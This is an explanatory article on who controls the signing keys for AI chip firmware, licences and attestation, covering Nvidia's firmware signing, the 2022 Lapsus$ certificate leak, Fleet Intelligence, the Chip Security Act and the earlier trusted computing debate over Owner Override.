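# Who holds the keys to AI chips: custody of signing keys, firmware updates and operating licences

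## How a chip decides whose software it will run

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, is a processor built for the large volumes of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Besides its arithmetic units, it contains several smaller components that run firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its functions. A chip with secure boot checks its firmware at start-up and runs only firmware that carries a valid digital signature. The manufacturer normally holds the key that makes those signatures. Whoever holds the key can sign new firmware that changes what every chip of that model does, in any country and long after the sale.

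For most of the industry's history, control over which software a chip runs was an ordinary product security issue. It has become a political one because policy researchers now propose that chips enforce rules. For example, a chip might stop working without a current licence or refuse to join a cluster above a certain size. Whoever can sign a chip's software controls which rules it enforces, so these proposals raise the question of who should hold the signing keys.

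### Keys and signatures

A signature scheme works with a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The private half is the signing key, which its holder keeps secret. The public half goes to anyone who needs to check signatures. To sign a file, the holder first computes its hash, a short fingerprint of fixed length (commonly 256 bits) that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. For a firmware file *m*, a signing key *sk* and a public key *pk*:

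signature = Sign(*sk*, Hash(*m*))

Verify(*pk*, Hash(*m*), signature) = accept or reject

Nobody has a practical way to produce a valid signature without the signing key, *sk*. A valid signature therefore shows that the file has not changed since it was signed and that someone able to use the key approved it. It does not show that the code is safe or that the approver knew what was in it.

### One update, from build server to running chip

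When a chipmaker repairs a flaw in its firmware, a build server compiles the source code into an image, the file of instructions that the chip will run. During development, engineers sign trial versions with test keys, which chips in the field do not accept. In *Security Considerations for Code Signing*, a white paper from the US standards agency NIST and the National Security Agency, Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018) advise makers to keep test and production keys under separate roots of trust, so that a leaked test key cannot be used to sign firmware that production chips will accept.

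The image travels with a manifest, a small file that describes it. In the car industry, according to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), the manifest gives the version, the control unit the image is meant for and a rollback counter. The signature has to cover the manifest as well as the code, or an attacker could relabel an old image as a new one.

The build server should not hold the production key. It runs a lot of third-party code, and Encryption Consulting, a vendor of signing services, counts it among the parts of the process most exposed to compromise. Instead it sends the hash to a separate signing service. One or more approvers examine the release and submit it with their approval, the service checks that the package meets the maker's requirements, and a hardware security module (HSM) produces the signature. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that uses a private key without revealing it, so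 staff can work with the same key for years without seeing it. This protects the key from being copied, but the HSM does not check whether an image is malicious, so it will sign a malicious one that arrives with the right approvals.

Makers commonly keep their most important key out of daily use. They use a root key to authorise subordinate keys, which they use to sign releases. If a subordinate key leaks, the maker can use the root to authorise a replacement. *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2026), a draft from the Internet Research Task Force, describes the usual arrangement, with the root in an offline HSM and a subordinate key available at any time. Getting access to an offline root can take days, or even months if several people must bring keys to a locked room, and staff who need an urgent fix may create a way around the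 procedure. Some organisations create a root key, sign enough subordinate keys to last the product's lifetime, and then destroy the root.

*A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021), which covers small connected devices, lets a firmware image travel by USB stick, radio or a third party's download servers, because the protection is on the image and its manifest. A hostile server cannot alter the update without breaking the signature, but it can still withhold it.

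When the chip next starts, its root of trust runs first. This small, fixed part of the chip compares the signer's public key with a value that the factory burned into fuses, which are bits that can be written only once. It then checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which checks the next piece, and so on up to the main firmware. This chain of checks is called secure boot. If a piece of firmware fails its check, the device has to fall back on another valid copy or fetch a new one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes a similar arrangement on the H100, with keys fused onto the chip at manufacture and secure boot that verifies signed firmware.

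A signature check alone would still accept an old, flawed version of the firmware, because its signature remains valid after the maker releases a fix. The chip therefore also keeps an anti-rollback counter, a number that can only rise. If the counter stands at *c*, the chip accepts firmware version *v* only when the signature is valid and *v* ≥ *c*. Once the new version is in place, the chip can raise *c* to *v*, which prevents anyone from reinstalling older versions with known security holes. The counter is also indispensable for enforcing rules through firmware. If version 7 lets a chip join any cluster and version 8 sets a limit, an owner who can reinstall version 7 can avoid the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this protection critical for firmware-based regulations that change over time. The signer can't return to version 7 either,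 so if version 8 turns out to be faulty and has already raised the counter, only a newer signed release can repair the chip.

Moran and colleagues describe an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution". Everything in the sequence above exists to settle the word "authorized".

### Five powers behind one word

A chip can hold several public keys for different purposes. What each key can authorise depends on the code that uses it. A designer can therefore separate at least five powers and give them to different holders.

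The broadest power in everyday use is signing firmware. Whoever holds the signing key can replace the code that runs the chip, including any code that measures or limits what the owner does. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that adding rules to existing AI chips by update would require the maker's help, because the designs are proprietary and the chips require the maker's signature.

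A licence is a signed message that lets a particular chip operate for a set time or amount of work. Signing licences gives narrower control than signing firmware, because the licence signer cannot rewrite the chip's code. But the licence signer can stop the chip by not issuing a new licence, whereas a firmware signer cannot stop a chip that has no licence check by withholding updates. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a scheme called offline licensing, in which the chip uses up its licence as it computes and then slows down or switches off. Ansari cites a version from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its performance. Some network equipment already checks a vendor's licence before it operates, and Richardson notes that the key for this check may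 differ from the key for software updates.

A signed policy update changes the rules a chip enforces without changing its firmware. CNAS gives the example of a cap on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, with parameters the exporter can adjust as AI development changes. The firmware's author decides how much power the policy signer has. If the firmware accepts any cap between 64 and 10,000 chips, the signer can only choose a number in that range. If it accepts arbitrary rules, the signer comes close to controlling the firmware.

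Richardson points out that publishing a list of trusted keys usually does no harm, but that adding, replacing or removing a key does. Moran and colleagues use the term Trust Provisioning Authority for the party that distributes trusted keys and authorization policies to devices. This party, typically the manufacturer, may delegate rights to others.

The fifth power is vouching for a chip's identity. Each chip can contain its own private key, and the maker signs a certificate that ties this key to a serial number. The chip uses the key for attestation, a signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. An inspector who relies on attestation relies on the maker's certificates and on how the chip got its key. Richardson distinguishes keys that the device generates for itself, keys that the factory generates and installs, and keys that both sides derive from a shared secret seed.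 With the first method, the private key never leaves the device, though the maker may be unable to verify that the device's random numbers are good. With the other two, the maker's side has the key at some point, and anyone who copied it there could forge that chip's statements.

The firmware key gives its holder more power than the licence key does. If a regulator keeps the licence key secure in an HSM but the chipmaker holds the firmware key, the chipmaker can sign firmware that contains a different licence key or omits the licence check. Secure boot will accept that firmware, and the chip will stop using the regulator's key, even though the key is still secret and mathematically valid. The regulator cannot use its licence key to override the chipmaker in the same way. Whoever can change the checking code, or the list of keys it uses, can remove every power that depends on them, so a proposal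 that stores a regulator's key inside manufacturer-signed firmware leaves the manufacturer in control.

Designers have two options, both with drawbacks. They can fix the check and its key in the silicon, where updates cannot change them, but then nobody can repair them either. Cooper and colleagues advise against permanent trusted keys because there is no remedy if the matching private key leaks. Alternatively, designers can require more than one signature on the firmware itself. Moran and colleagues describe devices in critical infrastructure that reject an update unless both its author and the device's operator have signed it. This prevents the author from acting alone, but it also lets either side block repairs. Attestation helps somewhat as well, since it lets an inspector see that the firmware has changed, as long as the firmware signer cannot also forge the attestation. That condition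 is hard to meet when one company both signs the firmware and vouches for the chips.

### The candidates

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes pairing AI chips with a tamper-proof processor that enforces rules, but leaves open who would set and update those rules. That power could go to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

Chipmakers usually hold the signing keys. They wrote the firmware and can repair it quickly, but others have to trust them not to "abuse their usual authority to sign firmware updates" (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025).

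The **chip's owner** has the best reason to object to an unwanted update. According to a summary of NIST's firmware guidance by the trade publication TechTarget, the manufacturer authenticates an update and the owner authorises it. However, an owner who held the only signing keys could sign firmware that removed any rule meant to bind them, so giving the owner sole custody protects the customer but is nearly useless for enforcement.

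One government could hold the licence or policy key, most plausibly the one that controls the chips' export. CNAS favours building governance features into chips, but cites the Clipper chip as a warning. That National Security Agency design was supposed to increase security, but contained a back door that let officials read private data. Ansari objects to remote shutdown because a single authority able to disable chips abroad would have geopolitical leverage that many states will find unacceptable. He regards this as a harder obstacle than the engineering.

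**Several parties** could hold the power jointly under k-of-n approval, which requires at least *k* of *n* key holders to agree before anything is signed. The chip can check each holder's signature separately, or the holders can use a threshold signature, which never assembles the whole private key in one place. Misuse requires *k* holders to collude or lose their keys to the same thief, while *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block a signature by refusing or being absent. With three of five, both numbers are three. With five of five, misuse takes all five holders, and any one of them can block a signature. Splitting a secret among several people is established practice, but Ansari rates multiparty control of AI training runs as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled how to choose the signatories or what the chip should do when one of them does not answer.

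An **international body** would be a single custodian created by many states and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such proposals are at the conceptual stage or not far past it. The body would still have a building, a host country and staff who can approve a signature, so it too would have to decide whether one person could approve it alone or several must agree.

### Four ways custody fails

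Any of these arrangements can go wrong in four ways, and they call for different defences.

Anyone who steals a signing key can make firmware that every affected device accepts as genuine. For car makers, *Automotive HSMs* describes the danger as malicious but validly signed firmware across a whole fleet. The usual response is to revoke the key, so that devices stop accepting it, and then rotate to a new one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a stolen key need not create a permanent hole, because revocation is a common function. This is true of intermediate keys, but much less so of the key that authorises updates, because its replacement has to be sent through the same update channel that the thief can now use. Richardson is more pessimistic and says the maker may have to recall every device for servicing with special equipment, or replace the hardware.

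**The signer is deceived, disloyal or mistaken.** The key stays in the hardware security module but is used to put a valid signature on something the organisation would never knowingly have released. This can happen when an intruder slips code into the build, an insider approves something harmful, or a tired engineer makes a mistake. Once somebody notices, recovery can be easier than after a key theft, because the maker can revoke the bad item and keep the key.

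A government can order the custodian of a signing key to sign something or to refuse. Cooper and colleagues list five threats to a signing system but leave out lawful orders, which makes sense in advice to companies about keeping attackers out. A chip's owner in another country, however, may see little difference between an attacker and the signer's own government. Requiring more approvers does not help if one court can order all of them to comply.

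A signing key can become unavailable because a fire destroys it, the only person with the password dies, or a committee cannot agree to use it. Firmware already signed keeps working, but the maker cannot issue fixes. Richardson considers losing a firmware signing key as catastrophic as having it stolen, with a recall the likely result. Operating licences leave less time to solve the problem. Fail-closed chips stop working when a required authorization is missing, so they stop once their current licences run out, even if the key was lost by accident. Fail-open chips keep working without a new licence, so an owner can escape the rules by blocking the next one.

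## Nvidia as sole signer of its chips' firmware

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips and the only party that can sign firmware for its data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI developers use. It has published a fair amount about how its GPUs check signatures, but very little about who produces those signatures and how.

### What the chips check

Nvidia traces firmware authentication on its data-centre GPUs back to the V100, launched in 2017. That chip used AES, a cipher in which the same secret key produces and checks an authentication code, so each chip had to contain a secret. A public-key signature avoids this. The next two generations, Turing and Ampere, added encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and defences against fault injection, in which an attacker physically disturbs a chip so that it skips a check. The Hopper generation, which includes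 the H100, added a root of trust on the GPU and measured boot, in which the chip records which firmware it started so that it can report this later through attestation.

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how firmware is verified and loaded on Hopper GPUs and the following generation, Blackwell. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU, starts from read-only memory when the power comes on. Later, the driver, the program through which the host computer controls the GPU, sends the FSP the location of a first piece of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP checks the signature and starts this firmware, which then verifies and loads the GPU's main firmware.

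The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so the check would keep nobody out unless the chip also compared that key with the value in its fuses. The kernel documentation does not mention this comparison, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), refers to a key fused onto the GPU and states that secure boot runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

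Some H100 boards have a second firmware check outside the GPU. On one version, the H100 NVL, a separate chip called the CEC authenticates the stored firmware before the GPU may start from it, according to Nvidia's product brief, quoted in Petrie (2024), *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. The brief also lists rollback protection and key revocation among the CEC's functions.

Petrie infers from the H100's rollback protection that the chip has secure memory for storing a minimum firmware version, although it isn't clear how much of that memory is free. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that Nvidia's confidential computing mode should withstand. This mode hides a customer's data and code from whoever operates the server. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, customers who use it on Hopper boards with firmware 1.8.0 or later have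 no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier. "Not supported" could mean that the hardware refuses the older version or only that Nvidia won't help customers install it.

### What Nvidia does not publish

These documents describe which checks the chip performs. They don't cover who at Nvidia can approve a release, how many approvals a signature needs, whether an HSM holds the key, or whether one key covers several generations of chip. They also don't explain who decides on a revocation, how a chip would be made to trust a replacement for a leaked key, or what Nvidia would do if a government ordered it to sign something. Petrie describes public documentation of AI chips' security features as quite limited.

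Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public list of approvers would show attackers whom to bribe or threaten. Publishing the number of approvals required, or an outside auditor's confirmation that the rule exists, would carry much less risk.

The rest of the security design assumes an honest signer. The threats that Nertney and Mandakolathur list for confidential computing include attacks on software, on encryption and, at a basic level, on the hardware, but not a malicious or compromised firmware signer. Attestation can show a customer that a cloud company is running the wrong firmware, but it would not expose a hidden function in firmware that Nvidia itself had signed, because the chip would correctly report that it was running an official release. Petrie warns that an attacker could get an employee to add such a back door. Preventing this depends on internal procedures, which outsiders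 cannot assess.

Nvidia is also one of the companies behind Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that lets a chip's owner sign firmware alongside the vendor. However, the documents on Hopper and Blackwell mention only Nvidia's signature.

### What sole control means for everyone else

Nouveau is an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs, which volunteers wrote largely by reverse-engineering the hardware. From the second generation of Nvidia's Maxwell chips, which went on sale in 2014, the GPU reserved some functions for firmware signed by Nvidia and would not run firmware that Nouveau's developers wrote for them. The developers had to wait more than a year for Nvidia to publish the first signed files for these cards, and the files did not include what they needed to raise the clock speed. Under Nouveau, the cards therefore stayed at their low startup speed, far below what Nvidia's driver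 achieved.

The situation later improved because Nvidia changed its practice. In 2022 it released open-source driver code for its newer GPUs, along with signed firmware that others could distribute. In early 2024 Linux gained a version of Nouveau that used this firmware to run those GPUs at proper speeds. Nova, the newer open driver described in the kernel documentation, also depends on Nvidia's signed firmware. Its developers can change any of the driver's code, but they still have to give the FSP an image that Nvidia signed.

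Nvidia could hinder Nouveau's developers just by withholding a signature, without a lawsuit or a hostile update. A government that wanted to run its own audited firmware on Nvidia chips would also need Nvidia's signature, as would a security researcher with a patch for a flaw that Nvidia had not fixed. Some of the firmware is encrypted, so outsiders may also be unable to read the code they have to trust. The signature requirement does protect people who rent GPUs, because a cloud company cannot install doctored firmware to spy on them.

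Nvidia has also used its control to restrict what owners do with their chips. In 2021 it limited how fast some consumer graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, because miners were buying up cards that it wanted to sell to gamers. The limit relied on the driver, the firmware and the chip working together. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit on one model, so no one had to steal a signing key to bypass it.

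Petrie thinks an operating licence would probably be simpler to build than the mining limit, because a licence check does not have to recognise what kind of work the chip is doing. He estimates three months for a firmware-only proof of concept and six for a more robust version, and suggests that an update could add the check to chips already sold. Owners would still have to install the update, so he proposes making installation a condition of future chip purchases or of the warranty. That would work on large companies that keep buying chips, but it would do little about a smuggler whose chips already run older firmware and who has no dealings with Nvidia.

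In August 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia said that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Nvidia could still sign firmware with a remote shutdown function in future, and customers who want assurance against that have to rely on its policy.

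### The 2022 breach

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. The files it published included two code-signing certificates, with their private keys, that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, including drivers. A code-signing certificate ties a public key to a company's name, so that a computer can display the company as a program's publisher. The two certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018.

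The certificates remained useful to criminals because Windows made an exception for drivers signed with certain older certificates, so that old hardware would keep working. Within days, security researchers found malicious programs carrying Nvidia's signature, including remote-access tools, the password stealer Mimikatz, and copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals often misuse. The signature could make these programs look like legitimate Nvidia software to Windows and some security products. Microsoft offered administrators ways to block the certificates, but a blanket block risked disabling genuine old Nvidia drivers.

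The leaked certificates gave nobody control of a GPU's firmware, because Windows checks a driver's certificate on the host computer, while the GPU checks firmware against Nvidia's own key. No malicious GPU firmware with a valid Nvidia signature has been publicly reported since the breach. The group also demanded that Nvidia issue firmware without the mining limit, which weakly suggests that it lacked the firmware keys, since with them it could have made that firmware itself. However, Nvidia has not published a full list of what the group took, so outsiders cannot rule out a wider loss.

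Microsoft could limit the damage from Nvidia's leaked certificates because it controlled the check that accepted them. For GPU firmware, Nvidia both signs the releases and writes the code that checks the signatures. If a firmware key were stolen, Nvidia could respond without waiting for another company, but no other company could step in if Nvidia were slow.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as optional software for data-centre operators to monitor their GPUs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it became generally available in May 2026. An open-source program on each server collects data without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the software also uses attestation to confirm that a chip is genuine and its configuration intact.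 It supports the older Hopper chips without attestation.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The data would help the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, audit where the chips are. Nvidia told CBS News that the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs (*Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The company also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. It gave no date for the requirement to take effect and, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out, no specific penalties for operators who do not comply.

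The figure of 100,000 is small compared with the trade it is meant to police. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone, though none had shipped by then.

Fleet Intelligence lets Nvidia monitor chips but gives it no new signing power. The program is read-only, so it can show that a chip has stopped reporting but cannot stop the chip or replace its firmware. If an operator removes the program, the missing reports may prompt an inspection, but the GPUs keep working. Nvidia can then refuse to sell that operator more chips. To make a chip's operation depend on reporting, Nvidia would have to use the firmware signing key it already holds, and the reported announcement includes no such plan.

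The tool extends Nvidia's role in vouching for chips. Government auditors would rely on a service run by Nvidia for data about chips that Nvidia sold and whose identities it certifies. Outsiders can read the open-source program to see what data leaves the server, but they cannot see how Nvidia's cloud service processes it. This is awkward for an export audit because Nvidia has a commercial interest in the result.

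### The Chip Security Act

US legislators want to make some form of chip tracking compulsory. Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga and others introduced a matching bill in the House. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a version of the bill as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require exported data-centre AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country of concern.

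The definition is broad and includes measures that involve no cryptography. The mechanism can be hardware, firmware, software or physical security. The bill's examples are periodic on-site audits or inventories, location checks through a trusted server, and periodic confirmations by a US-headquartered company (or another entity that the Secretary of Commerce finds reliable) that all the chips are accounted for. The bill calls these confirmations "attestations", but they are statements by a company, not signed messages from a chip. The Secretary may also accept other mechanisms that show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted.

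The location checks measure how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. If the reply takes *t* seconds and *c* is the speed of light, the chip can be no further away than *ct*/2, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because its connection may be slow. The chip has to sign its reply with its own private key, so anyone who copied that key could use a machine near the server to impersonate a chip that had been moved elsewhere.

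Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They estimate that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 new servers would be needed, at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the tracking requirements were burdensome and called for a technical feasibility review first. The June 2026 text partly meets that request by providing for an assessment and a report to Congress before any requirement takes effect. An earlier version would have allowed 180 days for implementation.

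| Time after enactment | What the Secretary of Commerce must do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on possible mechanisms, their costs and a plan for introducing them |
| 270 days | Propose regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism on covered exports |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Assess and report on possible improvements |

If the bill became law in late December 2026, the report would be due in July 2027 and the requirement in December 2027. The Secretary may use only techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment, which favours software that already exists, such as Fleet Intelligence.

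Under a rule for interpreting the section (a "rule of construction"), nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity. (Geofencing would stop or limit a chip outside a permitted area.) This is weaker than a ban, because another rule in the same list leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers intact. The definition of a security mechanism gives more protection, since the mechanism has to help show where a chip has gone, and a kill switch alone does not do that.

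The bill does not assign custody of any key. It allows the Secretary to verify a chip's location and owner, keep a register of exported chips and demand information from companies in the supply chain, but none of these powers involves signing firmware. Under another rule of construction, the bill does not direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This favours the status quo, because any checks would then have to come through software or firmware, and only Nvidia can sign the firmware for its chips. The requirements fall on chip designers and exempt companies that only manufacture chips for others. The Commerce Department could still write custody conditions, such as a minimum number of approvers, into its regulations, but the bill does not direct it to.

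The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The Senate version included the Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*). Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed had agreed the day before to include it in the final defence package with minimal changes. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for the last half century.

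### The 2026 inquiries

The Act gained support in November 2026 because of a controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *The New York Times* had reported that US intelligence officials regarded a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, as a Chinese intelligence asset with ties to Huang. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation on 8 November into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted Huang. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, before the investigation finished.

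Huang has said there is no evidence of chip diversion, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded. Members of Congress have focused on where Nvidia's chips went and whether the company complied with export controls. None of these reports contains an allegation that a foreign agency gained access to Nvidia's signing keys, or that Huang can authorise a signature himself.

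Nvidia responded by setting up a board committee on national security and export controls and creating the posts of chief compliance officer, chief security officer and vice president for global intelligence and national security. All three will report to Huang. The accounts of these appointments do not mention firmware signing. If Nvidia had a k-of-n signing rule that no executive could override, pressure on the chief executive alone would not be enough to obtain a signature. Nvidia has not disclosed whether it has such a rule.

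## The trusted computing dispute over who controls a computer's keys

The industry began arguing in 2002 over who should control the keys inside ordinary PCs, long before anyone proposed licences for AI chips. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), a group of companies led by Intel, had published a specification for a security chip in 2000, and by May 2002 IBM was selling laptops that contained one. The next month, Microsoft's plans for Palladium became public. Palladium would have added a protected area to Windows, built on similar hardware. In April 2003 the new Trusted Computing Group (TCG) took over TCPA's specifications. Microsoft renamed its project the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base.

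### What the chip did

The chip, known as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), had less power over a PC than an H100's root of trust has over the GPU. It could not stop any software from running. Safford (2002), an IBM researcher with one of the chips in his own machine, describes it in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* as a device that accepts requests and sends back replies.

As the PC starts, each program sends the TPM a hash of the next one before running it. The TPM combines these hashes in its Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs):

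new PCR value = Hash(old PCR value ‖ hash of the next program)

The symbol ‖ means appending one value to the other. Software can add to this record but can't set it to a value of its choice, so changing a program changes the record.

The TPM uses the record for sealed storage and attestation. In sealed storage, it encrypts a secret and releases it only if the registers hold the same values as before. In attestation, it signs the register values together with a number chosen by whoever requests the report, so the PC can't replay an old one. *An Overview of Palladium*, a set of slides by the Microsoft software architect LaMacchia, explains how a remote server checks the signature, the certificate on the signing key and the reported software. Palladium would have added isolated memory and a protected path from the keyboard to the screen.

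### Three objections

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, posted the first version of his *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* on 26 June 2002. His main argument is economic. An application can encrypt its files so that only approved software can open them, and its author can run a server that sets the rules for those files. The software vendor, rather than the PC's owner, then controls what the PC does with them. The 2003 revision, *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, gives the example of a law firm that wants to leave Microsoft Office and holds protected documents from a thousand clients. The firm would need a signed permission from each client. Anderson also expected courts and police to use the vendor's power once they noticed it, and told a meeting in Berlin that a future US president might have a button that turned off all the PCs in China.

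Some of Anderson's technical claims were wrong. He had written that the chip controlled start-up and checked hardware and software against approved and revoked lists. Safford replied that the specification contained no such lists and that the chip could not control execution. Anderson's revision describes the chip as passive but moves the lists to Microsoft's part of the system. His economic argument doesn't depend on them, since a vendor needs only sealed files and a rule server.

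Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, cared less about markets than about who controls a computer. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he called the plan "treacherous computing" because the machine would contain keys hidden from its owner, which programs would use to enforce rules downloaded from elsewhere. If the owner refused new rules, some functions would stop working. Reading the rules before buying would not help much, because the vendor could change them once the customer depended on the product. Stallman accepted that many of the claimed security benefits were real but thought they were minor compared with the loss of freedom. That judgement is hard to refute on technical grounds, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who values those benefits more highly.

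Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had the narrowest objection. In *Trusted Computing*, Schoen (2003) approved of the basic purpose of isolated memory, protected input and output, and sealed storage. He objected to attestation because it reports a virus's changes to a PC and the owner's deliberate changes in the same way. At the time, some banks' websites demanded Microsoft's browser, and customers with other browsers set them to identify themselves as Microsoft's, which attestation would have exposed. A file server could also have used attestation to turn away Samba, a free program that works with Windows file sharing because its developers studied Microsoft's protocol.

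This could happen without any plan to exclude competitors. A bank that accepts attestations has to decide which software is safe, and researching an unusual configuration costs money. Schoen (2004) points out in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* that the bank has little reason to pay for this. Users of minority software would pay to make it compatible, but their effort would be wasted if the bank never approved it.

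### Owner Override

Schoen's remedy was to let the owner make the chip lie. An early version appeared in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002), and Schoen, in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, explained it to Linux users. Suppose that a server sends a PC the random number *n*, that the TPM's registers hold the values *P*, and that *k* is the TPM's private attestation key. The normal reply is:

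report = Sign(*k*, *n* ‖ *P*)

To use the override, the owner proves ownership to the TPM and performs a physical action at the machine, such as pressing a key during start-up. TCPA's design already required a check of this kind for sensitive operations, so that malicious software could not impersonate a person. The owner then enters a different set of values, *P′*, perhaps those of a PC with only approved software. The TPM signs them as if they were in its registers:

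report = Sign(*k*, *n* ‖ *P′*)

The server receives a valid signature from the right signing key and can't detect that the owner intervened. A report containing *P* used to show that the PC was running *P*, but now it shows only that the PC is running *P* or that its owner chose to report that it is. The owner can still use attestation to detect tampering, because a virus can't physically press the key needed to produce a false report.

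The same feature defeats any rule that relies on attestation to bind the owner. A film company, for example, might send a film only to a player that prevents copying. The owner could run a modified player, report the approved one, and receive the film. More frequent reports would not help, because the owner could falsify those too. The company would have to trust the owner, which it had hoped to avoid. Schoen intended this result for consumers and accepted that it would also rule out some useful applications, such as preventing cheating in online games. An employer could still enforce rules on its employees, because it would own the PCs.

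Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* endorsed the idea, but TCG's members resisted it. Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), a blog post defending trusted computing, compared the idea to fixing the limits of certificates by letting anyone forge them, and said EFF might as well ask for attestation to be removed. The comparison is accurate for a server that distrusts the computer's owner, but attestation would still be useful to a bank that trusts its customer, which could learn from it that a virus had altered the customer's PC.

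### What the defenders said

Defenders of trusted computing most often replied that nobody had to use the chip. Safford noted that owners could disable IBM's version in the PC's settings or unplug it. Microsoft (2003) promised that users would decide whether to enable Palladium and which programs could use it, and denied that it would delete unlicensed software. Schoen answered that by this standard someone "controls" a computer if they can switch it on and off. Anderson expected that by 2008 turning the system off might be intolerable, because the owner would lose access to protected files and online banking. Unlimited Freedom thought competition would solve this, since a company with less restrictive terms could win over unhappy customers. Whether being able to turn the chip off protects owners therefore depends on how many suppliers they can choose from.

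The defenders also had a strong case on malware. Programs commonly kept private keys on the hard disk, where an intruder could copy them. A TPM can generate a key internally and never release it unencrypted, so a virus may be able to use the key while it controls the PC but can't copy it. Microsoft admitted that Palladium would not stop viruses on its own, though antivirus software could use it to protect itself. Schoen welcomed these protections, and Owner Override would have kept them. The malware argument is a reason to put the chip in PCs, but not a reason to stop owners from overriding its reports.

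The argument that does conflict with Owner Override is that people sometimes need an honest report from a machine they don't own. TCG's members gave the example of two companies that share trade secrets under a contract. If either could falsify its computers' reports, its promise to protect the other's documents would be less reliable. Microsoft mentioned medical records held on someone else's computer. Schoen considered the market for such uses mostly speculative but took the problem seriously. He suggested independent third parties could issue certificates that only named organisations could check, so that two companies could rely on each other's PCs without every website gaining the same power over the public.

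The TPM was poorly suited to this third use. According to Safford, its designers meant it to protect owners from outside attacks and did not try to make it resist an owner with laboratory equipment.

### What became of the plans

Microsoft never released Palladium as planned. *When Will Microsoft Be Trusted?* (Brooks, 2006) already described it in the past tense. Some of its ideas survived in BitLocker, the disk encryption introduced with Windows Vista, which can use a TPM to hold the disk's key. The TPM became standard equipment, and Windows 11 has officially required one since 2021. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman called the PC's TPM a "total failure" as a tool for enforcing copy restrictions and saw no immediate reason to avoid it. He withdrew that reassurance in 2022 because the newer TPM 2.0 supported remote attestation.

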